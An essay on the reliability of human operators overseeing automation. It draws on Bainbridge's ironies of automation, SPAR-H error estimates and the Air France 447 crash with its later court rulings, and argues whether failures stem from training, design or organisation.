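# Undertrained operators, rare accidents and the reliability of human oversight

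## What a human operator adds to a reliable machine

In human oversight, a person called the operator monitors an automated system, can correct, override or stop it, and must step in when it fails. This is the usual way to run a machine that works well but not perfectly. Airline pilots watch an autopilot for most of a flight, control-room crews watch the systems that keep a reactor or refinery steady, and a growing number of office workers check what an AI system has drafted or decided.

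In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth (2014) credit automation with making hazardous industries safer and more reliable. They add that it has also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the equipment works as designed but an accident still happens. Of 75 fatal accidents in the world's commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012, most involved no major component failure. Such accidents are rare and tend to come from combinations of circumstances that nobody had foreseen. How many of them a better-prepared operator would have prevented is disputed.

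### A driver in a traffic jam

Cars with "Level 2" assistance steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads, while the driver keeps watching and stays responsible. Testers working with AAA, the American motoring association, drove five such cars for about 16 hours each in heavy daytime traffic on Los Angeles highways (*2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems*, 2025). They logged 533 notable events, an average of one every 9.1 minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of them. The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in, followed by poor lane-keeping and then by failure to move off again after stopping in a queue, which is more of a nuisance than a danger.

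A demand is an occasion when the automation fails or reaches its limit and the operator must act. A takeover is when the operator takes control. The test drivers faced a demand roughly every eleven minutes, and at that rate nobody forgets how to take over or needs reminding that the car makes mistakes.

The rate depends on the system. A notable event came every 6.7 minutes on average in the cars that require hands on the wheel, and every 20.1 minutes in the cars that allow hands off. So the drivers of the hands-off cars got about a third of the practice and had less reason to keep watching the road. Five cars are too few for a firm comparison of the two designs, but better automation still means fewer demands on the operator. In aviation or nuclear power, the serious demands can be years apart for any one person.

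### Notice, diagnose, choose, act

When the machine needs the operator to step in, the operator must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out in time. These four tasks paraphrase the ones in *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 review for which a team at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two national laboratories went through thousands of papers on human performance. The review adds teamwork as a fifth function. People move back and forth between the tasks, so the order is only a rough guide.

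Noticing a change takes attention, and the senses take in far more than a person can attend to. A crowded panel can therefore overwhelm the operator, while one with too few clear signals can leave an important change unnoticed. Training matters even at this stage because it affects what a reading means to the operator. Attention also declines over time, and in vigilance experiments people miss more of the rare signals the longer they watch.

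Diagnosis takes knowledge above all. Operators fit the readings into a mental model of the situation, and that model guides which readings they look at next, so a wrong model can last a long time. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737 that was approaching Amsterdam in February 2009 with a faulty radio altimeter on the captain's side. The crew knew that the altimeter had failed but did not realise that the automatic throttle was using its false readings. The throttle's indicator would have shown the same message if the throttle had been behaving as they expected. The throttle gave too little thrust for the approach, the aircraft stalled, and the crew failed to recover it.

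The third task is deciding what to do, and in a nuclear control room written procedures determine most of those decisions. Operators still form their own idea of what has to happen and use the procedure to confirm it. When no procedure applies, they have only their expertise. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake and tsunami cut off all electrical power to several reactors, so operators could not monitor or control the cooling. They had no procedure for this, and they connected car batteries to the sensors to get readings. Feary and Roth cite this improvisation as evidence against treating people as merely the weak link.

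The NRC's reviewers divide failures of action into slips, where a person does something other than what they intended, and lapses, where a person forgets a step or does it at the wrong time. Acting takes practice, but practice alone does not eliminate slips, because they are typically made by skilled people who are distracted during familiar, nearly automatic work.

The operator has to complete all four tasks in the time available, which varies widely. *Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction* (Taylor and Rasmussen, 1976) observes that accidents in process plants typically develop from a disturbed balance of mass or energy. The disturbance takes time to build up, and this delay makes correction possible. A reactor crew may have half an hour, while a driver whose car has failed to respond to a vehicle cutting in has a second or two.

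An error in any of the four tasks can ruin the takeover. If errors in the tasks are independent, an operator who is to succeed in 95% of takeovers can get each task wrong only about 1.3% of the time.

### How often accidents happen

The operator failure probability is the chance that the operator does not respond correctly in time, given a demand. If every failed response ends in an accident, then:

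**accident rate = rate of demands × operator failure probability**

This is only arithmetic, but it has an awkward consequence, which an example with invented numbers brings out.

| Illustrative case | Demands | Operator fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original automation, practised operator | 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| Automation ten times better, unpractised operator | 1 per 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 per 20,000 hours |
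| Automation ten times better, operator still at 5% | 1 per 10,000 hours | 5% | 1 per 200,000 hours |

In the second row, the engineers have made the machine ten times more reliable, but the accident rate is unchanged. Someone who considered only the machine would expect the result in the third row.

The operator would get much worse for lack of practice. Someone who works 800 hours a year would face a demand every 15 months with the original automation, but only about every 12 years with the improved version, or two or three times in a career. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how better automation gives operators less practice for the situations that still need them. The remaining demands may also be harder than the old ones, since engineers tend to fix the failures they understand.

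False alarms make things worse. Suppose the instruments raise one every 1,000 hours, whatever the state of the automation. Half of all alarms are real with the original machine, but only one in eleven is real with the improved one, so an operator who assumes an instrument fault will usually be right. Taylor and Rasmussen give the example of a power station operator who was instructed to disconnect load if the frequency meter fell below 58 cycles per second. An operator who has seen such readings only from a bad meter may reasonably recalibrate the meter instead. They report that this happened during the American blackout of 1965 and led to the loss of a generator.

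The table uses 50% to keep the arithmetic simple. Only data can show how far real operators deteriorate, but because a probability cannot exceed one, an operator who initially fails 5% of the time can get at most twenty times worse. Automation that improves by more than a factor of twenty therefore lowers the accident rate even if the operator becomes useless. The operator's contribution still shrinks, from preventing 19 of every 20 accidents the machine would otherwise have had at a 5% failure rate to preventing one of every two at 50%.

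Few real figures exist for what human operators contribute. Holbrook and Null, writing for NASA, cite cockpit observations in which pilots stepped in to manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. They contrast this with the usual statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the American pilots' union ALPA, combines similar figures. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. With interventions on 20% of those flights and human error in 80% of accidents, that works out to about 157,000 interventions for every error that contributed to an accident.

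The number of accidents averted is smaller than 157,000, because many malfunctions are minor, crews rehearse the common ones, and plenty of those flights would have landed safely if nobody had done anything. The figure does correct a bias in the records, since investigators study failed takeovers and rarely count successful ones. It also shows how much the failure probability depends on what one counts as a demand. The probability is tiny over all malfunctions but could be much higher for the rare and confusing ones, and an average over all flights would hide the difference.

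### A second operator with the same training

Adding a second operator is an obvious remedy. If each operator fails on 5% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of demands. With one demand per 1,000 hours, accidents would drop from one in 20,000 hours to one in 400,000.

However, independence is a strong assumption, because two people who took the same course from the same manual will share its gaps. If half of each operator's failures come from something neither of them learned, both will fail for that reason 2.5% of the time. They will also both fail for independent reasons about 0.06% of the time, which brings the total to about 2.6%, or one accident in 39,000 hours. The second operator therefore roughly halves the accident rate, rather than reducing it twentyfold as the simple calculation predicted. Adding a third or a tenth operator from the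 same course would help very little, because the chance that they all fail would still be at least 2.5%.

The Amsterdam accident shows how such a gap arises. The airline and the manufacturer, Boeing, both knew of the altimeter fault, but neither understood it well. Boeing's written procedure for an altimeter that had failed before departure advised against using the associated automatic throttle for the approach. But Boeing did not consider the fault a safety hazard and so, according to Feary and Roth, did not address it through training or stronger alerts. Another pilot from the same background would probably have had the same blind spot, so someone with different training might have helped more than an equally good pilot with the same training.

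### What a clean record proves

If operators rarely have to intervene, their past performance gives an organisation little data for estimating their failure probability, and a spotless record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for these cases. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. An operator who fails on each demand with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n demands without a failure. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

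Sixty drills without a mistake give an upper bound of 4.9% on an operator's failure rate. That only just rules out an operator who fails one time in twenty, who would have a 4.6% chance of producing the same record. Twenty clean drills are much less informative, because the same operator would manage them more than a third of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean drills.

Real demands don't provide evidence any faster. At one every 12.5 years, a single operator would need 750 years to face sixty of them. A large airline or utility can pool the records of many people, but the result describes the average operator and can hide a few bad ones.

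The rule holds only for independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A crew that repeats one drill sixty times has learned that drill, and its later successes are little evidence of how it would handle any other failure. If the crew also knows that a drill is coming, the drill doesn't test whether it would notice a failure without warning.

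### Putting a number on operator error

To estimate the risk from a plant, nuclear engineers need the probability that its crew will fail at a given task, and they cannot wait 750 years for it. The methods for estimating this probability are called human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. The NRC published the current version in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883.

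SPAR-H sorts what operators do into diagnosis and action. Each has a base probability of error: 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, among them stress, available time, training and the quality of the displays. A selection:

| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience and training | × 10 | × 3 |
| High experience and training | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
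| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Barely adequate time | × 10 | × 10 |
| No procedure available | × 50 | × 50 |
| Missing or misleading displays | × 50 | × 50 |
| Poor work processes | × 2 | × 5 |

Suppose a crew must work out the cause of an alarm and then operate a valve, under high stress but with normal time, displays and procedures. With low training, the probability of failure is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2 for the diagnosis and 0.001 × 2 × 3 = 0.006 for the action. SPAR-H adds the two, which gives about 21%. The total is 2.2% with normal training and 1.1% with high training. At one demand per 10,000 hours, a crew with low training would have an accident about every 49,000 hours, and a crew with high training about every 909,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from diagnosis.

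Boring and Blackman (2007) traced the history of the multipliers in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Blackman knew that history first-hand because he helped develop the method. The base probability for diagnosis is the value that an older handbook, THERP, gives for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to identify a fault. The base probability for action matches a 1975 estimate of how often someone operates a switch wrongly. The developers used their judgement to match most of the multipliers to entries in THERP, and estimated those they could not match.

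The training factors have especially little evidence behind them. The first version of the method, from 1995, had a multiplier of 10 for poorly trained beginners in both kinds of task. The developers later cut the figure for action to 3, based on expert judgement. The nearest THERP entries that Boring and Blackman list for low training have a multiplier of only 2. They list no THERP source for the current high-training value, and they describe the credits for better-than-normal conditions in general as judgement, set cautiously to avoid overstating the operator's reliability. They also say that the method does not guarantee valid estimates. If the multiplier of 2 were right for both tasks, the badly trained crew in the example would fail 4.4% of the time instead of 21%.

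Taylor and Rasmussen raised a more basic objection in 1976, before SPAR-H existed. They argued that failure data from a task people perform often have no relation to the probability of failure when the same task comes up rarely, as part of an emergency. People do the frequent task by reflex but have to reason consciously through the rare one, and Taylor and Rasmussen held that no weighting factor can convert the failure rate for one into the failure rate for the other. In their view, prediction is feasible only for familiar tasks that operators keep up through regular use or exercise, which excludes many of the cases where an estimate would be most wanted.

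The NRC acknowledged in its 2016 review that estimates for the same event can vary with the method and with the analyst who applies it. Its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, models a human action through five functions similar to those in the review, and IDHEAS-DATA compiles the human-error data behind that method. This is an improvement on multipliers that a few experts agreed on among themselves, although data on rare emergencies remain scarce.

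SPAR-H is still useful as a record of what experienced analysts believed. They thought a misdiagnosis could be ten times more likely with poor training and fifty times more likely with a misleading display or a missing procedure. They gave a factor of only two to poor work processes, a category that includes plant culture and management. Other specialists would rank the causes quite differently.

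There are four competing explanations for why operators fail at rare demands. The first is that their training does not give them the knowledge and practice they need for the failures they will actually meet. The second is that designers give them a job that hardly anyone could do well, with obscure displays and too little time. The third is that organisations make the same people reliable or unreliable through staffing, workload, procedures and the way managers respond to warnings. The fourth is that people cannot keep a close watch on a machine that almost never fails, however well trained they are.

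## The view that operators are not trained for the failures they meet

Pilots and control-room crews train more than most workers. People who still blame their accidents on a lack of training argue that the courses cover only normal operation and a short list of standard emergencies. The failure they eventually meet is a different one, or a familiar one in conditions that the course left out.

A lack of training can explain an accident only if the operator lacked something that a course could have supplied, and having it would have improved the chance of avoiding the accident. Training records often show whether the first condition is met. The second is much harder to establish, and French courts have disagreed about it over a single crash.

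### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She asked what happens to people who used to run a process by hand when a computer takes over and they stay on to watch it.

Operators can lose manual skill when a computer runs the plant. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output smoothly and quickly, with very few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The difference lies in judging how much to adjust and when, and these are the parts of a physical skill that suffer most from disuse. Someone who was good at the job before the computer came may therefore control the plant like a beginner when taking over. They have to wait and see what each adjustment does, where a practised operator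 would know in advance, and if the result looks wrong, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than on an ordinary day.

Diagnosis depends on knowledge, and Bainbridge made two claims about it. First, people recall efficiently only what they use often. She asked her readers to think of a school subject in which they had once passed an exam. Second, people develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and finding out whether they were right. Classroom theory is not enough without practical exercises, because trainees have nothing to connect it to and nothing in their work reminds them of it. The second claim matters more for operators hired after the automation arrived, who may have only watched the machine work and so never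 developed the knowledge that a veteran might forget.

An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up more of their own predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. When automation fails suddenly, the operator has to act on what they can learn from a few glances.

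In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had earlier run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations to have. If that is right, an automated plant can keep a good record for decades and then get worse as its older staff retire, without any change to the machine or any obvious mistake. Some operators apparently wanted to keep practising manual control. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

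Operators get plenty of experience in their daily work when alarms are frequent, but the owner of a plant that hardly ever needs them has to supply that experience some other way. She therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

### Is the investment worth it?

The invented numbers from the previous section help to judge that claim. With the improved automation, a demand came every 12.5 years. Suppose one simulator session a year keeps the operator's failure probability at 5% instead of 50%. The operator then attends about a dozen sessions for every real demand, and the sessions prevent one accident in every 28 years of that operator's work. They pay for themselves if an accident costs more than 28 sessions, and in aviation or nuclear power it costs vastly more.

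If the machine becomes ten times better again and the two failure probabilities stay the same, the break-even point rises to about 280 sessions. As practice disappears, operators need more training, but that training can prevent fewer accidents because there are fewer demands. If a machine's worst failure is a spoiled batch of paint, its owner will at some point do better to accept the failure than to train for it. The "may" in Bainbridge's conclusion is therefore necessary, and her case is strongest where a single accident is catastrophic.

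Her practical suggestions were modest. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that idea is "laughable", they need a simulator. A very primitive one can teach them how a process behaves, but they need a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions. For failures that leave little time, she proposed that operators rehearse manual responses until they no longer have to think about them. These responses would "buy time" to work out what had happened.

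She acknowledged that such rehearsed responses help only if engineers can be sure they have covered every kind of failure. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave if it has never occurred. Training for extreme situations therefore has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For instance, an instructor can pick an improbable failure that the trainees have never heard of and let them work it out from the available information. Learning to match a panel to the name of a fault is not enough. Written procedures are not enough either, because they cannot cover every possibility and the operator has to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

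Bainbridge ran no experiment. She cited studies that compared experienced with inexperienced operators, but an experienced operator who is out of practice is not quite the same as a beginner, and only later experiments on pilots could measure how much skill fades. It is also an open question whether anyone can teach general strategies for a failure that nobody has rehearsed, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Still, her argument is specific enough to compare with an accident. It implies that a crew who mostly watch an autopilot and have to take over at once in conditions they never practised will tend to handle the controls roughly and then misread the result.

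### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down. The data on its recorders had survived, so the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, could reconstruct the flight nearly second by second in its *Final Report* (2012).

An airliner calculates its speed using Pitot probes, small tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. At high altitude, ice crystals occasionally enter the tubes faster than the heating can clear them, and the speed readings become wrong until the ice melts, usually after a minute or two. This probably happened to Flight 447 at 2:10 a.m. UTC. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The younger, aged 32, was flying.

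When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. Normally the A330's computers prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, losing lift because the air meets them at too steep an angle. In alternate law, the crew get only a warning. They therefore had to take over in the dark and in light turbulence, without the stall protection they were used to.

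| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The younger co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds; the nose is rising towards 11° |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 44 s | The nose is back to just above 6° and the rolling is under control |
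| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 s; the pilot flying selects maximum thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The initial fault lasted about a minute, during which the crew had to do little more than hold the aircraft roughly as it was, with the nose two or three degrees up. Instead, the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. By the time the instruments had recovered, it was stalling, and the co-pilot kept raising the nose. During the stall, the air met the wings at an angle of more than 40°.

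The crew noticed the loss of the speed readings quickly, within eleven seconds, but nearly everything after that went wrong. They did not connect the lost speeds with the written procedure for that situation, and they never diagnosed the stall, so they did not take the actions that would have ended it. The handling was rough in the way Bainbridge had described. In the first seconds, the pilot flying moved his control stick from side to side, almost from stop to stop, to correct a roll.

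### What the co-pilots had practised

The BEA's lists of each pilot's training show that all of them had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings during the 2008–2009 training season, so a complete lack of training on the problem cannot explain the accident. One co-pilot did the exercise in December 2008, and the co-pilot who was flying did it in February 2009, four months before the accident.

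Neither co-pilot had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and neither had practised flying by hand there. The margins at that height are so small that a movement harmless near the ground can set off the stall warning. At 44 seconds, when the aircraft was briefly under control, the air was meeting the wings at slightly less than 5°, and the warning started at about 6°.

Both co-pilots first qualified on a smaller Airbus, the A320, one in 1998 and the other in 2004, and Air France's courses in those years did not include the unreliable-airspeed exercise. Their later courses for the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, covered only the differences from types they already flew. An omission from the first course could therefore go uncorrected, because each later course relied on the earlier ones to have covered the basics.

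The captain had trained differently, at another airline, Air Inter. In 1997 he did the airspeed exercise there in a session that also included a study of flight at 35,000 feet, and an earlier course there had included a simulator stall at 33,000 feet. He was the only one of the three pilots whose listed training included anything like this, but he was out of the cockpit for the minute and a half when it might have helped. He had done these exercises more than a decade earlier, so nobody can be sure how much he would have remembered.

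Ordinary flying would not have made up for the gap in their training. In the six months before the accident, the co-pilot who was flying had logged 368 hours and 16 landings, or one landing per 23 hours. His colleague had logged 204 hours and 9 landings, and had flown the outward leg to Rio because he needed recent experience to keep his rating valid. Both would have spent most of those hours watching an autopilot. They were legally current and experienced, with 2,936 and 6,547 total hours respectively, but hardly any of that time can have taught them how an A330 handles when flown manually at cruising altitude.

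However, the co-pilot who was flying had held a glider licence since 2001, and glider pilots learn about stalls early. He had also trained in the simulator to recognise and counter an approaching stall. He surely knew what a stall was, so the training he needed was not in elementary aerodynamics. Bainbridge's point about recall may explain more here than ignorance does, since a pilot may not remember what he learned in a glider or a classroom when he is in a dark cockpit full of alarms.

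### Seventeen other crews

If the training was at fault, other crews with similar training should have had similar trouble. The BEA asked whether a different crew in the same situation would have responded in the same way. Crews' accounts of seventeen other events in similar conditions provide part of the answer.

Those crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some could not decide which procedure to choose among so many warnings. Others were certain that their speed readings were wrong and took the procedure's title to mean that it was for cases of doubt. The stall warning surprised them, and many tended to think it was inconsistent with what else they saw. Some controlled the nose and the thrust first, which is roughly what the procedure called for.

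These crews survived and could describe what happened, so both sides can cite their accounts. Those who blame training can argue that the confusion on Flight 447 was common and that the two co-pilots had an ordinary gap in their knowledge. Airbus and Air France could reply that seventeen crews with much the same gap kept control of their aircraft, which suggests that the Flight 447 crew made unusual mistakes.

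The reply is weaker than it sounds because seventeen successes are a small sample. If each crew had a 5% chance of losing the aircraft, all seventeen would still avoid a loss 42% of the time. With 95% confidence, the seventeen successes rule out only a failure probability above about 16%. The BEA gathered the events to learn from them, not to estimate a rate, so these figures are only a guide. They do show that a dangerous weakness could have been widespread among crews without causing an accident in any of those events.

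### Probes, displays and sidesticks

There is also plenty of evidence for blaming the aircraft. The probes iced up in conditions beyond those they were qualified for. The ECAM, the screen that reports faults, listed consequences such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, but the pilots had to infer the cause. It has room for seven lines, and lower-priority messages appear only after the crew clear the earlier ones.

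Other displays were misleading. On each pilot's main screen, two bars called the flight director show where to point the nose. They disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed and came back whenever at least two agreed. They indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute for ten seconds in the first half-minute, and a climb of 1,400 feet a minute through most of the long stall warning. Nobody can know whether the co-pilot was following them. The Airbus procedure required the crew to switch the bars off, but Air France had split that procedure in two, and the version for a crew who judged that the flight was not in danger omitted the reminder to do so.

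The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the computers to accept as valid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. It could easily have seemed to him that lowering the nose caused the stall. Finally, the two sidesticks on an A330 are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The co-pilot on the left asked several times for a descent, and later took control briefly before his colleague took it back. Neither announced it.

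All this weakens the training explanation less than one might expect. According to the BEA, a crew can be relied on in such an emergency only if the signs stand out and are credible, the displays make an initial diagnosis possible, and the crew have rehearsed their first actions until they become reflexes. Where the displays do not make the diagnosis possible, the BEA wrote, specific training has to make up for it. By that standard, an obscure display increases the training that a company must provide. Equally, a better display would have made the missing training less important.

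Training could probably have helped most in the first 45 seconds. Holding a set nose angle and thrust while someone looks up the tables is the kind of rehearsed response that Bainbridge recommended to gain time, and some of the seventeen crews did something like it. Later, with the aircraft deep in a stall and the warning working backwards, the crew had to work out what was wrong, and their instruments made that very difficult. Practice in stall recovery helps a pilot who knows that the aircraft has stalled. At that stage a reliable warning might have helped more than another simulator session, although a crew with the right training might never have reached it.

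### From acquittal to conviction

France's criminal courts had to decide whether anyone was to blame, a question the BEA by law does not address. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in August 2019. But an appeal court sent it to trial, and on 17 April 2023 the trial court in Paris acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

The court found the companies careless but acquitted them because it found that nobody could prove a "certain causal link" between their errors and the accident, as DW reported in *France*. According to Daily Sabah, the court found four acts of imprudence or negligence by Airbus, which included failing to replace probe models that seemed to ice up more often and withholding information from airlines. It faulted Air France for the way it had circulated a note about the probes to its pilots.

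The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but appealed against it ten days later. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as quoted in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

The court's own list, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), contains six faults, four by Airbus and two by Air France:

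- Airbus did not program the ECAM to show a message explaining the cause of the fault in its first seconds.
- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident.
- It kept the probe failure in the category "major" when "hazardous" would have allowed the European regulator to order changes in procedures and training, and would have made it possible to ground the aircraft.
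- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew, which delayed their decisions about training.
- Air France gave its crews no training, or unsuitable training, for the situation that Flight 447 met.
- It made poor use of its own pilots' reports of repeated probe icing in 2008 and 2009.

Training comes up in four of the six faults, and three of those four are the manufacturer's, which is perhaps the most surprising feature of the judgment. An airline can only train its pilots for failures it knows about, and the manufacturer is the company most likely to hear of them from every airline. In 2023 the judges faulted Air France over a note about the probes, whereas the appeal court found fault with the training itself.

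The judges found, in nearly the same words for each fault, that it had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. They rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. They concluded that the missing stall procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly, relying on experts who thought the aircraft was recoverable at 35,000 feet. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because the crew would first have had to recognise the stall. The finding about Air France's training is easier to defend, because the right training could have helped in the first minute, before the aircraft stalled.

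Even so, it is hard to say that better training would "certainly" have prevented a particular accident. If poor training makes a misdiagnosis ten times more likely, as in the SPAR-H method, then about nine in ten misdiagnoses by poorly trained crews would not have happened with normal training. If the true multiplier is two, as the older handbook entries suggest, the share is only half. With either figure, a judge still cannot tell whether normal training would have prevented a particular crew's misdiagnosis. A judge can therefore believe that better training would have prevented many such accidents and still hesitate, as the trial court did, to say that it would certainly have prevented this one. The appeal judges did not have to go quite that far, because a fault can contribute to an accident without being enough to decide the outcome.

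Airbus and Air France announced that they would appeal the verdict to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and no ruling had emerged by early December 2026. Airbus, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), objected that the judgment contradicted the dismissal of 2019 and the acquittal of 2023. Air France noted that its criminal liability had twice "been ruled out", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial is possible if the court finds fault with the verdict.

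### A second airline, and the meaning of pilot error

Four months after that judgment, on 28 September 2026, a Paris court convicted another airline, the Spanish company Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000, again the maximum. Swiftair owned an MD-83 airliner that crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014 while chartered by Air Algérie to fly from Ouagadougou to Algiers, killing all 116 people on board. The judges held that negligence in the crew's training and practice had certainly contributed to the accident, and that the crew had not known how to respond, according to a Radio France Internationale report in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

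Swiftair's lawyers had pointed out that a Spanish court dismissed the same case, so judges have disagreed about this accident too, and it is too early to call the doctrine settled. But the two convictions rest on similar reasoning. In both, the court accepted that the crew had responded badly and then asked what the company had done to prepare them.

Companies tend to blame the operators rather than their training. *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (Arab News, 2026) notes that both companies had blamed pilot error. In the Swiftair case, a representative of the victims' families complained that the airline had tried to blame its pilots, then the autopilot and Boeing. After the Air France verdict, the president of the victims' association said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to the Reuters report *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty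 of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

The pilots did make errors, and the judgment does not change that. The BEA listed their control inputs among the causes in 2012, and analysts cited by Reuters doubted that the verdict would alter regulators' views of the crash. But the courts did change how "pilot error" can be used as a defence. If an employer could have foreseen a failure but never had its pilots practise handling it, a pilot's mishandling of that failure becomes evidence against the employer. It can also become evidence against the manufacturer, if the manufacturer knew of the failure and was slow to share what it knew.

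The fines give companies little reason to care, since €225,000 comes to about €1,000 for each person who died on Flight 447. Damage to their reputations and the prospect of seventeen years in court may matter more to them. The Paris appeal judges' reasoning also affects how to read the 80% figure for human error in aviation accidents. That figure covers all accidents in which somebody made a mistake, including those in which an airline or manufacturer had left that person unprepared. By the judges' reasoning, those accidents are company failures as well.

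## The view that designers ask too much of operators

The French judges asked what Airbus and Air France had done to prepare their pilots. Some safety engineers would first ask what the designers expected the pilots to do. Designers who make a person the last safeguard of a machine have to assume that this person will take a certain action within a certain time. If ordinary people with ordinary training don't respond that way, the assumption was wrong from the start, and the accident exposes it. On this view, the operator's lack of training is a symptom of the designers' mistaken assumption.

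### Why operators get the blame

American railway workers in the nineteenth century had to step between two cars to couple them. Coupling accidents killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000 between 1888 and 1894, according to Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Managers blamed carelessness and said they could only tell the men to take more care. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, and by 1896 *Scientific American* was reporting a 35% fall in the death rate. The fall suggests that many of the deaths had been due to the design of the old couplers rather than to careless workers.

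Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives several reasons why investigators still blame operators so readily. They usually work backwards through a chain of events and tend to stop at the operator's action, because a poor design decision made years earlier is not an event in the chain. The less they know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. They can also nearly always find a broken rule, since experienced workers adapt written procedures to save time, even in nuclear plants. These shortcuts usually do no harm, but after an accident they look like its cause.

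Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know the outcome overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it, and they pick out the one reading that mattered from the dozens the crew could see. Leveson therefore wants investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person who took it.

Leveson gives the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators listed four causes, all of them failings of the crew. One was that the pilots did not return to basic radio navigation when the flight computer became confusing and gave them too much work. The investigators listed the computer's confusing features separately, as "contributory factors". An American jury later assigned 75% of the responsibility to the airline and the rest to two companies that had supplied parts of the navigation system. Leveson considers such percentages arbitrary,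 useful for dividing the bill but not for preventing accidents.

### The designer's model and the operator's

Designers form their idea of a machine before it is built. The real machine differs from that idea and keeps changing as parts wear and engineers modify it. But operators learn from courses and manuals based on the designers' idea, so they learn the designers' mistakes too. Like Bainbridge, Leveson thinks operators correct their picture of a machine only by using it, which includes experimenting and sometimes making mistakes. She adds that when automation has taken away that chance and errors follow, companies often respond by automating even more.

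One of her examples is a US Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup for the operator to open if the first valve failed. When an operator gave the command to open the first valve, both of its indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The operator had no reason to open the backup, and the system exploded. Engineers had wired the lights to show only that the valve had power. An operator who knew the designers' account of that panel perfectly would have made the same mistake. A similar indicator misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

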